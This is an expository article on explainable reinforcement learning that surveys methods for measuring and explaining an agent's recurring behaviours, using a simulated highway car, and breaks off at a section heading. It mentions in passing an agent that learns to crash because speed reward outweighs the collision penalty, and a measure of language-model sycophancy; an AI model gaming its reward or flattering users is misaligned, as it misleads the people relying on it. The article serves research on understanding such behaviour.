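# Explaining the recurring behaviour of reinforcement learning agents

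## What there is to explain in an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It receives a number after each action and shifts towards actions that bring higher totals over time, without being told which action is right. Researchers have applied the method to games and robots, and increasingly to medical treatment advice and driving. Training often produces a neural network that picks actions well but gives no reasons for them. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply those reasons. Much of its work concerns single decisions, but an agent's actions can each look reasonable and still, over hundreds of runs, form a pattern that its designers never wanted.

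### A small driving agent

A simulated car on a four-lane highway illustrates every part of the problem. The simulator, HighwayEnv, is a common test environment in the field. According to its documentation page, Farama's *Highway*, the car's task is to reach a high speed among fifty other vehicles without hitting any of them, and to keep to the right where possible.

The state is the situation at a given moment. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the simulator built for research on explanation. In this version, the agent receives a small table with the position and velocity of its own car and of the four nearest vehicles ahead. Strictly, this table is an observation rather than the full state, since it leaves out most of the traffic. An action is something the agent can do in a state. Farama lists five here: move one lane left, move one lane right, go faster,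 go slower, or leave things as they are.

After each step the agent receives a reward, which Rachum and colleagues write as

r = −1 × [collision] + 0.4 × v + 0.1 × ℓ

The bracket is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The speed term v rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and the lane term ℓ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. So a car doing 30 in the rightmost lane earns 0.5 per step, and a car doing 20 there earns 0.1.

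An episode is one run of the agent from a starting state to an end. By default it lasts 40 seconds, with one decision per second, unless a crash ends it early. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in all or part of an episode. The return is the total reward collected in the episode, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

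The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It gives each action a probability in each state. For instance, when a slow vehicle blocks the lane, the policy gives 0.7 to moving left and 0.2 to slowing down. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return.

The Q-value is the return expected from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Say the car is doing 25 in the rightmost lane, close behind a vehicle doing a little over 20, with forty steps left and γ at 0.9. Suppose, for simplicity, that speeds change at once. If the car speeds up, it earns 0.5, then crashes on the next step for −0.5, which ends the episode, so its return is 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.05. If it slows to 20 and stays behind, it earns 0.1 a step, for a return of about 1. If the next lane is free and it moves over at its present speed, it earns about 0.27 a step, for a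 return of about 2.6, so the agent has a good reason to overtake.

The agent can also have a reason to crash, even though no designer asked for collisions. Rachum and colleagues describe one training run in which the agent first learned to slow down and keep right, and their survival figure rose from 0.04 to 0.37 over the first million steps and to 0.85 by the fourth million. Then it learned to drive faster. Collisions increased again, but not enough to cancel the reward gained from the extra speed. This is plausible given the reward formula. Going from 20 to 30 adds 0.4 to the reward at each step, so three steps at the higher speed outweigh the one-point penalty for a crash, although a crash also forfeits any reward from the rest of the episode.

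### Five objects of explanation

"Why does the car drive like that?" can mean several things. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of the field and counted the papers that address each kind of question. The counts below are theirs, and the questions apply their categories to the driving agent.

| What needs explaining | Question about the driving agent | Papers counted |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did the car move left at second 12 of this run? | 105 |
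| One trajectory | Which moments in this run led to the crash? | 11 |
| A recurring behaviour | Why does the car so often speed up when it is close behind another? | none found |
| The whole policy | How does the car drive in general? | 192 |
| The course of learning | Why did it begin to drive faster, and crash more, after four million steps? | 17 |

They also list a further target, the objective the agent is optimizing, and cite three papers on it. The middle row, behaviour, is their own addition. A behaviour is a pattern of action that recurs over many episodes, in some situations and to some degree. They propose to express it as a number computed from the policy. To the best of their knowledge, no surveyed method lets a user name such a pattern and ask why it occurs.

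These categories are not settled. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence or an action, and notes that the field has no agreed taxonomy. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead distinguish the immediate context of an action, the training experiences and task components that led to the agent's behaviour, and the agent's long-term behaviour.

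The learning curve, a plot of reward against training time that comes with nearly every experiment, leaves most of the course of learning unexplained. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what performance scores omit: how the agent goes about the task, when it makes a long-term decision, and where its policy might fail. In the driving run, a rising return after four million steps would have concealed the rising number of crashes.

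### When every single action is defensible

Rachum and colleagues use an invented case to show why the middle row is needed. A music recommender chooses among millions of songs and does its job well, except that it plays *The Final Countdown* by the band Europe on 10% of queries. Its operators would urgently want to know why. Suppose they apply a method that explains single actions to one of those plays, where the listener had asked for rock anthems. The explanation might be the genre, the decade and the song's popularity. Those are good reasons to play it, and perhaps the true ones. But the operators could collect good reasons for a hundred such plays without learning why the song is played on 10% of queries, because that share is not a property of any one play.

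Rachum and colleagues' conclusion that there is nothing to explain at the level of the action is slightly too strong. If a recommender plays one song on 10% of queries, its policy might give that song a probability of 0.1 on every query, where a tiny fraction would be normal. Someone who could read the policy's probabilities for a single query would be right to find that puzzling. But the policy might instead play the song with certainty on one query in ten and never on the rest. The first policy favours the song everywhere, while the second mishandles a particular group of queries, so the repairs would presumably differ. Telling the two apart requires looking at many queries.

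Explaining the whole policy has the opposite problem. In an account of everything the recommender does for every listener, the explanation for the one song would be hard to find among details that are correct but irrelevant.

The problem also occurs in real systems. Rachum and colleagues point to a 2025 recall of 258 Zoox robotaxis for unexpected hard braking, which followed an investigation into two collisions in which motorcyclists hit Zoox robotaxis from behind. One hard stop near a motorcycle can look like caution, but a fleet that repeatedly brakes hard without need has a defect, whatever method produced its software.

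### Why this rather than that

Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gathers research showing that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. The thing that happened is called the fact, the expected alternative is the foil, and an answer that addresses both is a contrastive explanation. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, quoted in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), such an answer must cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

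The explanation depends on the foil, the alternative that the behaviour is compared with. The car moved left rather than slowing down because moving left keeps more of the speed reward. But if the question is why it moved left now rather than ten seconds ago, the answer is that there is now a gap in the left lane. For the recommender, the useful foil is a system that plays the song about as often as similar hits.

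van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turned the idea into a procedure. A user watching an agent cross a grid with traps and a monster can ask why it goes up and then right instead of right to the wall and then up. The procedure builds a second policy that follows the user's suggestion near the current state, simulates both policies, and reports the outcomes that only one of them leads to. In a pilot survey with 82 participants, people tended to favour explanations of the policy over explanations of a single action. The task was so simple, the authors caution, that the best single action was mostly obvious anyway.

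It is less clear whether contrast helps understanding. *Explaining Explanations in AI* reports an objection by the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who held that traditional theories of explanation can handle the comparison without a special theory. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) found no advantage for contrast in an experiment. Participants used a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to predict an agent's next move in a maze. Complete trees gave the action in every case. Contrastive trees instead referred participants to a simple rule they had memorized, wherever the agent followed that rule. The complete trees generally worked better when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. The study excluded 36 of its 87 recruits for failing the practice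 questions, so the result applies to people who are fairly comfortable with such diagrams.

### Decisions, policies and the network underneath

Much of the literature divides explanations into local and global. Amitai and Amir (2024), in *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, call an explanation local if it concerns the agent's decision in a specific state, and global if it describes the agent's overall strategy. An explanation of a recurring behaviour fits neither category well. It covers many episodes, as a global explanation does, but only some of the situations the agent faces.

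For many agents, the policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can inspect those weights and the activity they produce, or they can treat the network as a closed box and study what the agent does. Any agent's behaviour can be recorded and read without knowledge of the network, but a recording covers only the states the agent happened to visit, and many different inner workings could have produced it. Inspection could in principle reveal the mechanism, but the findings are hard to translate into statements about driving. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* calls the task uniquely challenging for agents whose networks carry a memory from step to step.

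Other methods produce something people can read, such as a decision tree trained to imitate the network or sentences that give a reason for each action. Milani and colleagues point out that the tree only approximates the policy. They are warier of the sentences, because a rationalization can be plausible without being valid, and it then raises trust in the agent without any basis in how the agent makes decisions.

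### Describing a strategy in advance

The proposal to describe an agent's behaviour as a whole, before anyone relies on it, began with *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018). Amir and colleagues observed that most work explained single decisions after they were made. But a person who must choose between two agents, work beside one, or decide how much freedom to give it needs to know beforehand what it is likely to do. There are far too many states to list the agent's action in each, and people are poor at working through a complicated decision procedure in their heads. Amir and colleagues therefore proposed showing the agent acting in a small number of carefully chosen situations and leaving out the underlying decision model.

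They broke the problem into three parts. An algorithm has to pick the states worth showing. Those states have to be presented in terms the user understands, since the agent's own representation may not be meaningful to them. And an interface has to let the user steer the summary and ask about situations it left out. For the first part, they suggested two sources of guidance. One is the agent itself. If its Q-values in a state differ widely between actions, the choice of action matters there, and the state may belong in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS, an early method, works this way. The other source is human judgement, which could be gathered by having people program their own agents for the task and noting which situations they thought worth distinguishing.

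*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the usual formal definition of a summary as a set of k trajectories, each made of l consecutive states and the actions taken in them. Because people have limited time, k has to be small, so the quality of a summary depends heavily on which trajectories are selected. Amir and colleagues wanted summaries to cover the states of interest to the user and also to convey context, such as how likely the agent is to meet each state. These goals conflict. Six clips of a car nearly colliding may be the most informative six available, but a viewer who sees only these may conclude that the car is nearly colliding all the time.

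Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a summary or other explanation avoids such errors. Theory can show that a notion such as "behaviour" has a coherent definition and what follows from it, but not that the definition helps anyone. Rachum and colleagues, for instance, implement no explanation method. Computational tests can show, without human viewers, whether the selected material contains enough information to work out what the agent does elsewhere. Experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps viewers predict an agent's actions or choose between agents more accurately, at least for the tasks and participants studied. Observing large training runs can show which patterns emerge and when, but seldom establishes what caused them without a comparison run.

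## Defining and measuring a behaviour

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), analysed many descriptions of people as statements about what they tend to do. As Rachum and colleagues report his account, a smoker is someone who is likely to light a pipe and smoke it in certain conditions. He is still a smoker while he is asleep. The idea applies easily to a reinforcement learning agent, because a policy is a collection of tendencies that covers states the agent is not currently in.

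Rachum and colleagues take four properties of behaviour from Ryle. A behaviour consists of actions that the agent tends to choose. It recurs in multiple episodes. It comes in degrees, so one policy can show it more strongly than another. It also has a scope, which means that only the agent's choices in certain states, or in certain parts of the action space, are relevant to it. Their example is a warehouse robot that "plays chicken" by moving too fast toward human workers. The robot chooses to speed up in separate incidents, to a greater or lesser extent, and only when it is heading toward someone, while how well it stacks boxes is outside the behaviour's scope.

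### One number for each policy

Rachum and colleagues then define a behaviour measure as any function m that takes a policy and returns a single number:

m : Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the real numbers. A larger value means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly.

The definition comes from evolutionary computation, a field that improves programs through variation and selection. Rachum and colleagues credit Lehman and Stanley with introducing "behavioural characterization" there in 2011. This function maps each policy to a point in a space of behaviours, so that a search can look for policies that behave differently. Two walking robots with the same speed could be far apart in this space if one hops and the other shuffles. Meyerson and colleagues (2016) developed a way for a program to learn the characterization, and Conti and colleagues (2018) brought the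 approach to deep reinforcement learning. Rachum and colleagues reduce the function's output to one number and use it to identify a behaviour that needs explaining.

Their measure for tailgating shows how this works:

m(π) = average over o in D_close of [1 − π(SLOWER | o)]

D_close is a set of observations in which the agent's car is close behind another, and π(SLOWER | o) is the probability that the policy slows down given observation o. Suppose the set has three observations, and the policy slows down in them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The values of 1 − π(SLOWER | o) are then 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, so their mean, m, is 0.7. After further training, the probabilities of slowing down are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, so the values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and m is 0.3. The agent has become less likely to tailgate, at least in these three situations.

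This formula counts every action except slowing down as tailgating, even a lane change. A policy that moves left with probability 0.7 and slows down with probability 0.2 scores 0.8, although it usually moves out from behind the other car. The sum of the probabilities of speeding up and of keeping the same speed and lane would be closer to what most drivers mean by tailgating.

Rachum and colleagues give similar formulas for other fields, and acknowledge that a complex domain may offer many correlated measures of the same behaviour. For sycophancy in a language model, they suggest the probability of the reply "You're right to push back". This measure is narrow, since a model could flatter its users with different phrasing and score close to zero. For the music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* too often, the natural measure is the song's average probability over a set of logged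 queries. The average doesn't show whether the policy favours the song everywhere or mishandles one group of queries, so someone would have to check the song's probability for each query.

### Why the observations stay fixed

All the measures Rachum and colleagues list are averages over a fixed set of observations. A practitioner can take the set from recordings of a reference policy or from stored training data, or make it up by hand. The set then stays the same when the policy changes.

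The alternative would be to run the agent and count how often it tailgates. That requires new episodes for every version of the policy, and the count varies with the luck of the traffic. It is also hard to work out how a small change in the network's weights would alter the count, because the change affects which situations the car gets into as well as what it does there. With fixed observations, the weights affect m only through the policy's output. The gradient of m, meaning the direction in which to change the weights so that m rises fastest, is then an ordinary calculation. For the three tailgating observations it is

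∇m = −⅓ × [∇π(SLOWER | o₁) + ∇π(SLOWER | o₂) + ∇π(SLOWER | o₃)]

and standard software computes each term without running the simulator.

The disadvantage of m is that it leaves out how often the situations in D_close arise. A car that always keeps its distance might never slow down if someone placed it close behind another vehicle. It would then score 1 for tailgating even though it never tailgates on the road. This is consistent with Ryle's view that a disposition can exist without being exercised, but an engineer would also want to know how often the agent gets into those situations.

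### Measures for contrastive questions

Questions of the form "why this rather than that?" can also become measures. Rachum and colleagues propose one that compares two actions in the same observation:

m(π) = π(a_P | o) − π(a_Q | o)

If the policy moves left with probability 0.7 and slows with probability 0.2, the measure for moving left rather than slowing is 0.5. Their other measure compares the same action in two observations:

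m(π) = π(a | o_P) − π(a | o_Q)

If the left lane has a gap in o_P but not in o_Q, this measures how much more likely the car is to move left when there is room. In both cases, the contrastive question becomes "why is m high?"

Rachum and colleagues use the term behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning (BXRL) for any method that produces an explanation for whatever measure m a user supplies. The explanation can take any form, such as a plot, a table or text, and they want user studies to compare the results. They do not implement such a method, but they take three existing methods, each designed to explain a particular number, and work out what would happen if m replaced that number.

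### Tracing a behaviour to training records

If the tailgating measure rises during training, a developer might want to know which experiences raised it. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a method for answering a similar question. It works with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains in rounds. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and stores a set of records. Each record includes the state, the action, the reward and an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the agent's average choice in that state. PPO then adjusts the weights to make actions with positive advantage more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one round.

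Each record pulls the weights in some direction, namely the gradient of the training objective L for that record. The quantity to be explained, f, also has a gradient. Hu and colleagues score record zᵢ by the inner product of the two:

Iᵢ = ⟨∇f(θ), ∇L(θ, zᵢ)⟩

where θ stands for the weights. If the two directions broadly agree, a small training step on the record raises f, and if they oppose each other it lowers f. Take a toy policy with just two weights and let ∇f be (0.3, −0.1). A record with training gradient (2, 1) scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and one with gradient (−1, 2) scores −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5. The full score adds up such products over every step in the round that uses the record.

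Hu and colleagues use two versions of f. One is log π(a | s), the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state. The other is a stand-in for expected return:

f(θ) = average over (s, a) of [log π(a | s) × Â(s, a)]

where the state-action pairs come from the policy at the start of the round and Â is the estimated advantage. It rises when better-than-average actions become more likely.

They applied the action version to a driving agent's choice to slow down when close behind another car, which is nearly the tailgating measure for a single state. Early in training, the most influential records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or some other action had a negative one, largely regardless of the situation. Later, the top records came mainly from states like the target, in which the car was tailing another. Near the end of learning, most scores were close to zero and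 dominated by noise.

To retarget the method, Rachum and colleagues replace f with m:

Iᵢ = ⟨∇m(π_θ), ∇L(θ, zᵢ)⟩

For tailgating, a high score would mark a record that made the agent less likely to slow down behind another car. Adding up the scores for each round would show when the behaviour emerged. The highest-scoring records might also have something in common, such as a stretch of traffic in which driving close happened to be rewarded.

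Some evidence suggests that the original scores carry useful information. When Hu and colleagues repeatedly removed records that scored badly for return, training needed 20–67% fewer rounds to match the standard method, depending on the environment. Removing records at random made training worse. In the grid world where they checked the cause, many of the harmful records had seriously wrong advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign.

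But the scores cover only one round, and a record also affects what data the agent collects afterwards. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) focuses on this later effect. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that some records in a simulated moon landing looked harmful within one round but helped over a longer period. They built an estimator that follows a record's effect through later rounds and compared it with TracIn, the gradient technique Hu and colleagues had adapted. They removed groups of records, retrained over two consecutive rounds, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. On two simulated robots, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, and 0.19 and 0.22 for the new estimator.

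These tests used return as the target, so the estimators could do better or worse with a measure of behaviour. But even the better estimator agreed only weakly with the results of retraining, so it is a poor basis for telling a developer which experiences taught a car to tailgate. A retargeted method would also need a control for records that have large gradients whatever the target. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) studied a language model and found that ranking training steps by gradient size alone did at least as well as the best targeted method in two of three runs.

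### Crediting what the agent observes

An agent may also tailgate because of the way it uses its inputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, measure how much each feature of the state, such as the distance to the next car, contributes to the agent's performance. Their method, SVERL-P, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. The share of feature i is

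φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and v(C) is the result when the agent can see only the features in C. So φᵢ is the average gain from revealing feature i, over all possible orders of revealing the features.

A trained policy expects all its inputs, so Beechey and colleagues need a way to hide some of them. They average the policy over states that share the visible features:

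π_C(a | s) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

Here s_C is the visible part of the state, and p gives more weight to states the agent visits often. In SVERL-P, v(C) is the expected return when the agent acts this way, either in one state or in every state. In one small grid world, the horizontal coordinate contributed 1.43 to the return across the whole environment and the vertical coordinate contributed 0.64.

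Rachum and colleagues would replace the return with the behaviour measure, so that v(C) becomes m(π_C). Suppose the car in the tailgating example observes only distance and relative speed. Then m is 0.9 when the car sees neither, 0.5 when it sees only distance, 0.8 when it sees only relative speed, and 0.3 when it sees both. Revealing distance first changes m by −0.4, and revealing it second changes m by −0.5, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.45. The value for relative speed is −0.15. The two values add up to −0.6, the whole change from 0.9 to 0.3, and the car's restraint depends mostly on seeing the distance.

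An example from Beechey and colleagues shows why return is the wrong target for explaining behaviour. An agent reaches a junction where left and right are equally good, and it turns left only if it sees a road sign. The sign determines what the agent does but doesn't affect its performance. Beechey and colleagues used the example to argue for explaining performance as well as behaviour, but someone asking why the agent turns left needs to know about the sign.

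They had also written down the Shapley calculation for the probability of a single action. Because Shapley values are additive, a feature's score for the tailgating measure is the negative of its average score for π(SLOWER | o) over the chosen observations. This adaptation seems to need the least new theory of the three.

This adaptation would take a lot of computation, though, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Rachum and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, and the highway observation is a table of 25 numbers, which has more than 33 million subsets. Beechey and Şimşek's later method, in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), needs less computation but introduces some error. Hiding features also requires an estimate of which states the agent visits, so the adaptation would still need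 recorded episodes even though m itself does not. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) cautions that the values are statistical contributions and do not identify causal mechanisms.

### The smallest change that would alter the behaviour

Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, explain a policy by finding a slightly different one that performs better or worse by a chosen amount. Their method, COUNTERPOL, looks for the policy π that minimizes

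|J(π) − R_target| + k × D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

J(π) is the expected return, R_target is the return the user asks for, and π₀ is the original policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the original ones. Deshmukh and colleagues average it over the states visited in sampled episodes, and k is the weight given to this divergence.

In their experiments, the method came close to the target returns. In a pole-balancing task, for example, it raised a policy's average return from 235.6 to 450.6, with a target of 450. The results for a simulated two-legged walker are more informative about behaviour. The original policy knelt on its right leg and strode with the left. With a higher target, the walker became upright and faster, and with a lower one it knelt more and dragged itself along. This suggests that kneeling reduced the agent's reward,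 although the descriptions are the authors' own reading of the recorded frames.

It is doubtful that such changes are the smallest possible. The divergence term tends to keep the policy too close to the original to reach the target, so after every few updates COUNTERPOL resets the reference point to the current policy. The term then penalizes only the distance from the latest reference point, and nothing directly limits the total change from the original. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that when the target is the highest possible return, the procedure is equivalent to a standard family of training algorithms, which can change a policy a great deal.

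In Rachum and colleagues' version, the user asks for a level of behaviour, m*, instead of a return:

|m(π) − m*| + k × D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The user might ask for a tailgating value of 0.3 instead of 0.7. The output would be a changed policy, for example with probabilities of slowing down of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 instead of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Someone would then have to compare the two policies and describe the difference. Rachum and colleagues imagine finding that, to make the car less prone to collisions, the policy must shift probability from speeding up to slowing down when a vehicle is close ahead, but can stay almost the same in other situations.

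They say that this version needs no rollouts, because m depends only on the policy. That is true of the first term, but the divergence must still be averaged over a set of states. If that set contained only the close-following observations, the policy could change freely on an empty road. Several different policies may also satisfy the formula about equally well. The result also describes only how the policy would have to differ, not why training produced the tailgating.

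### Six crashes on a simulated highway

To provide an environment for such methods, Rachum and colleagues rewrote the highway simulator in JAX, a programming library that can compute gradients through a program. Their version, HighJax, includes an interface where a user can browse recorded runs and define a behaviour by selecting states and actions. The package page, HumanCompatibleAI's *highjax rl*, calls this interface Octane.

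The behaviour they chose was steering or accelerating into other cars, which became more common in their training run once the agent had learned to drive faster. They picked six moments from training at which the agent moved left, moved right or sped up and crashed two steps later. In one of them, the car is in the rightmost lane with a slower vehicle directly ahead, and it accelerates. There are two moments for each action, and the measure is

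m_c(π) = ⅓ × [average π(LEFT | o) + average π(RIGHT | o) + average π(FASTER | o)]

with each average taken over the two observations for that action. Rachum and colleagues plot m_c over the course of training and describe it as a proof of concept.

The formula for m_c contains only action probabilities, but the authors chose the observations in hindsight, knowing that a crash had followed. If the other vehicles began to brake differently, the number of crashes could change while m_c stayed the same. A crash two steps after an action also does not prove that a different action would have avoided it. Six moments from training may well miss the circumstances in which another agent, or the same agent later on, tends to crash.

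No later work appears to have carried out any of the three adaptations. The closest work in driving may be *D'BEAST* (2026), which traces a trained policy's decisions to experiences that brought a penalty. It replays a fixed training log exactly, except that it leaves out either a whole update or only the penalty. This is a more direct test than gradient scores provide, but the paper explains a decision rather than a behaviour measure.

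### What the definition lets through

Rachum and colleagues' definition, "any function from a policy to a number", allows for the four properties they took from Ryle but does not require them, although they argue that it satisfies all four. Expected return is such a function, and they describe the training objective as a measure over policies. But return has no particular scope, and it depends on the traffic and the reward as well as on what the agent does. The definition also includes the probability of moving left in one exact observation, although an agent on a busy highway may never see that observation twice. It includes a function that returns 1 if the car is more likely than not to slow down and 0 otherwise, which has no degrees, and a function that returns 5 for every policy.

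The advantages that Rachum and colleagues claim for the definition, such as needing no rollouts, apply only to the narrower form in their examples, which averages a quantity computed from the policy's output over a fixed set of observations. Even this form guarantees recurrence only if the observations cover many separate situations. The two contrastive measures, as written, use one or two observations, so they would also have to be averaged over many observations to describe a recurring behaviour.

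The broad definition is useful because it treats return as one measure among others, so methods built to explain return can easily be adapted to other measures. But the definition doesn't ensure that a measure describes a behaviour, so the user has to check.

### The trouble with overtaking

Choosing the observations is the hardest part, and Rachum and colleagues use overtaking to show why. One policy might move left when the car ahead is 20 metres away, while another waits until the distance is 10 metres. If the measure is the probability of moving left at 20 metres, the first policy might score 0.9 and the second 0.05, although both overtake. Rachum and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that learn to place equivalent situations close together, so that a measure could treat the two manoeuvres as the same. Such a method would still need a standard for which differences matter, because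 a 10-metre difference may have no effect on whether a car overtakes but a large effect on whether it does so safely.

A policy can also behave arbitrarily in situations it never meets, since training gives it no reason to do anything sensible there. A careful driver might score badly on observations collected from a reckless one because the careful driver never gets that close to other cars. The problem grows when comparing hundreds of policies, each with its own habits. To address it, Rachum and colleagues point to statistical methods that estimate how often a policy would visit each situation relative to how often that situation appears in the data, and then reweight the observations. They also mention methods that bound a measure under worst-case changes. Reweighting would bring the measure closer to what the agent does on the road. However, the weights would depend on the policy, so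 the gradient would no longer be as simple, and reweighting cannot supply situations that are missing from the data.

Finally, overtaking takes several actions at different times: moving left, speeding up and moving back to the right. Averaging the three probabilities works poorly, because a car that always performs the first two steps and never the third scores 0.67 even though it never overtakes. Multiplying them gives that car a score of zero, but still doesn't account for whether the first action leads to a situation in which the second makes sense. Rachum and colleagues propose building such behaviours from options, which are short routines with their own start and end conditions, and joining them with a formal logic that can express the order of events. They add that existing algorithms can find candidate options automatically by looking for action sequences that occur often. However,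 a frequent sequence may not be one that a driver would call overtaking, so a person would still have to decide which ones count.

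## Selecting episodes to show

A behaviour measure helps someone who already suspects a particular pattern, but someone new to a trained agent usually has to watch it first. A simulator can produce thousands of episodes, far more than anyone will watch, and long stretches of them are dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. A viewer who gives up during that hour may miss what happens next.

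They therefore show only k clips of l steps each. They use clips rather than single states because one second of driving reveals very little. They compare the result to the videos that sports scouts make of promising players, though scouts tend to show only successes and a summary should include failures too.

In the experiments, agents played 50 games of a version of Pac-Man. A viewer saw five clips of each agent (k = 5), each 40 steps long (l = 40), for a total of 200 steps. Suitable values of k and l depend on the task. On the simulated highway, a 40-step clip would be a whole episode.

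### First clips and random clips

Showing the first k clips takes the least effort and is like watching the agent until time runs out. All the clips come from the beginning of the recording. In Pac-Man, the board is still full of pellets at that point, so the viewer never sees how the agent copes when only a few are left in awkward corners.

Drawing clips at random from the whole recording avoids this. On average, the clips show events in the proportions in which they happen. But five clips are a small sample. If 2% of all possible clips contain a near-collision, five random ones have only about a 10% chance of including any. If one is included, the viewer sees a near-collision in a fifth of the clips, ten times its real share.

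### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir wanted clips of moments when a lot is at stake. Choosing a street in a city matters little if the next turning leads to the same place at about the same time, whereas missing a highway exit can cause a long delay. They measure what is at stake with the agent's own Q-values:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst available actions. Saulières traces the idea to Clouse's 1996 work, and researchers had also used the measure to decide when one agent should advise another. When the highway car was close behind a slower vehicle, speeding up had the lowest Q-value, 0.05, and moving over had the highest, about 2.6, so the importance of that state is about 2.55.

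The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm computes this number while the agent plays. At every step of every game it does the following:

1. It adds the current state and action to a buffer of the latest 40 steps, and drops the oldest step if the buffer is full.
2. It computes I(s).
3. If fewer than 50 steps have passed since it last picked a state, it goes no further. This minimum gap prevents clips from overlapping.
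4. Otherwise, it picks the state if the summary still has room, or if I(s) exceeds the lowest importance in the summary. In a full summary, the new clip replaces the one with the lowest importance.
5. Ten steps after picking a state, it copies the buffer into the summary. The clip therefore contains 29 steps before the important state, the state itself and ten steps after it.

The summary is a priority queue, a list ordered by importance so that the program can quickly find the least important entry. Amir and Amir select clips during play because this takes less time and memory than storing all the games and searching them afterwards. This selection can also run while the agent is still learning.

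HIGHLIGHTS therefore does not always find the k most important states. Suppose the first state of the first game has an importance of 1. Because the summary is empty, the algorithm adds this state and then ignores the next 49. If a narrow escape with an importance of 13 comes 20 steps later, it is not eligible, and the clip of the opening ends too early to include it. An algorithm that searched stored games could avoid this, and Amir and Amir note that theirs is easy to adapt. The loss is probably small for events that recur, since another narrow escape is likely within 50 games.

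### Avoiding near duplicates

The most important states in a game often resemble one another, and a viewer learns little more from five clips of the same kind of escape than from one. Amir and Amir therefore made a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that accounts for diversity. For each new state, the algorithm finds the most similar state already in the summary and compares the importance of only those two. The new state's clip replaces the similar state's clip only if the new state is more important.

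A small invented example shows the difference. The summary has room for two clips, and the agent meets four states, A to D, in that order. B and C are near duplicates, and D resembles A more than it resembles B. The example ignores the minimum gap.

| State met | Importance | HIGHLIGHTS then holds | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an open corridor | 1 | A | A |
| B: a ghost one step away | 13 | A, B | A, B |
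| C: almost the same as B | 12.7 | B, C | A, B |
| D: a corridor with a power pellet | 4 | B, C | B, D |

When C arrives, HIGHLIGHTS compares its importance, 12.7, with the lowest in the summary, 1, and replaces A with C. It then rejects D, because D's importance of 4 is less than the new lowest, 12.7. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares C with B and rejects C, because 12.7 is less than 13. It then compares D with A and replaces A with D, because 4 is more than 1. HIGHLIGHTS ends with B and C, whose importances are 13 and 12.7, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV ends with B and D, whose importances are 13 and 4.

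The summary depends on the order of the states, though. Suppose that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV accepts any state while it has room, as HIGHLIGHTS does, and that B and C come first. They fill both places, and neither A nor D is important enough to displace them, so the summary keeps the near duplicates that the rule was meant to prevent.

The result also depends on how the program measures similarity. Amir and Amir suggest the ordinary geometric distance between two states' lists of features, but this can rate two states as very different because of a feature that doesn't matter to the viewer. The algorithms are still used despite this limitation. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which proposes written summaries of policies, used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study.

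### What a gap in Q-values can hide

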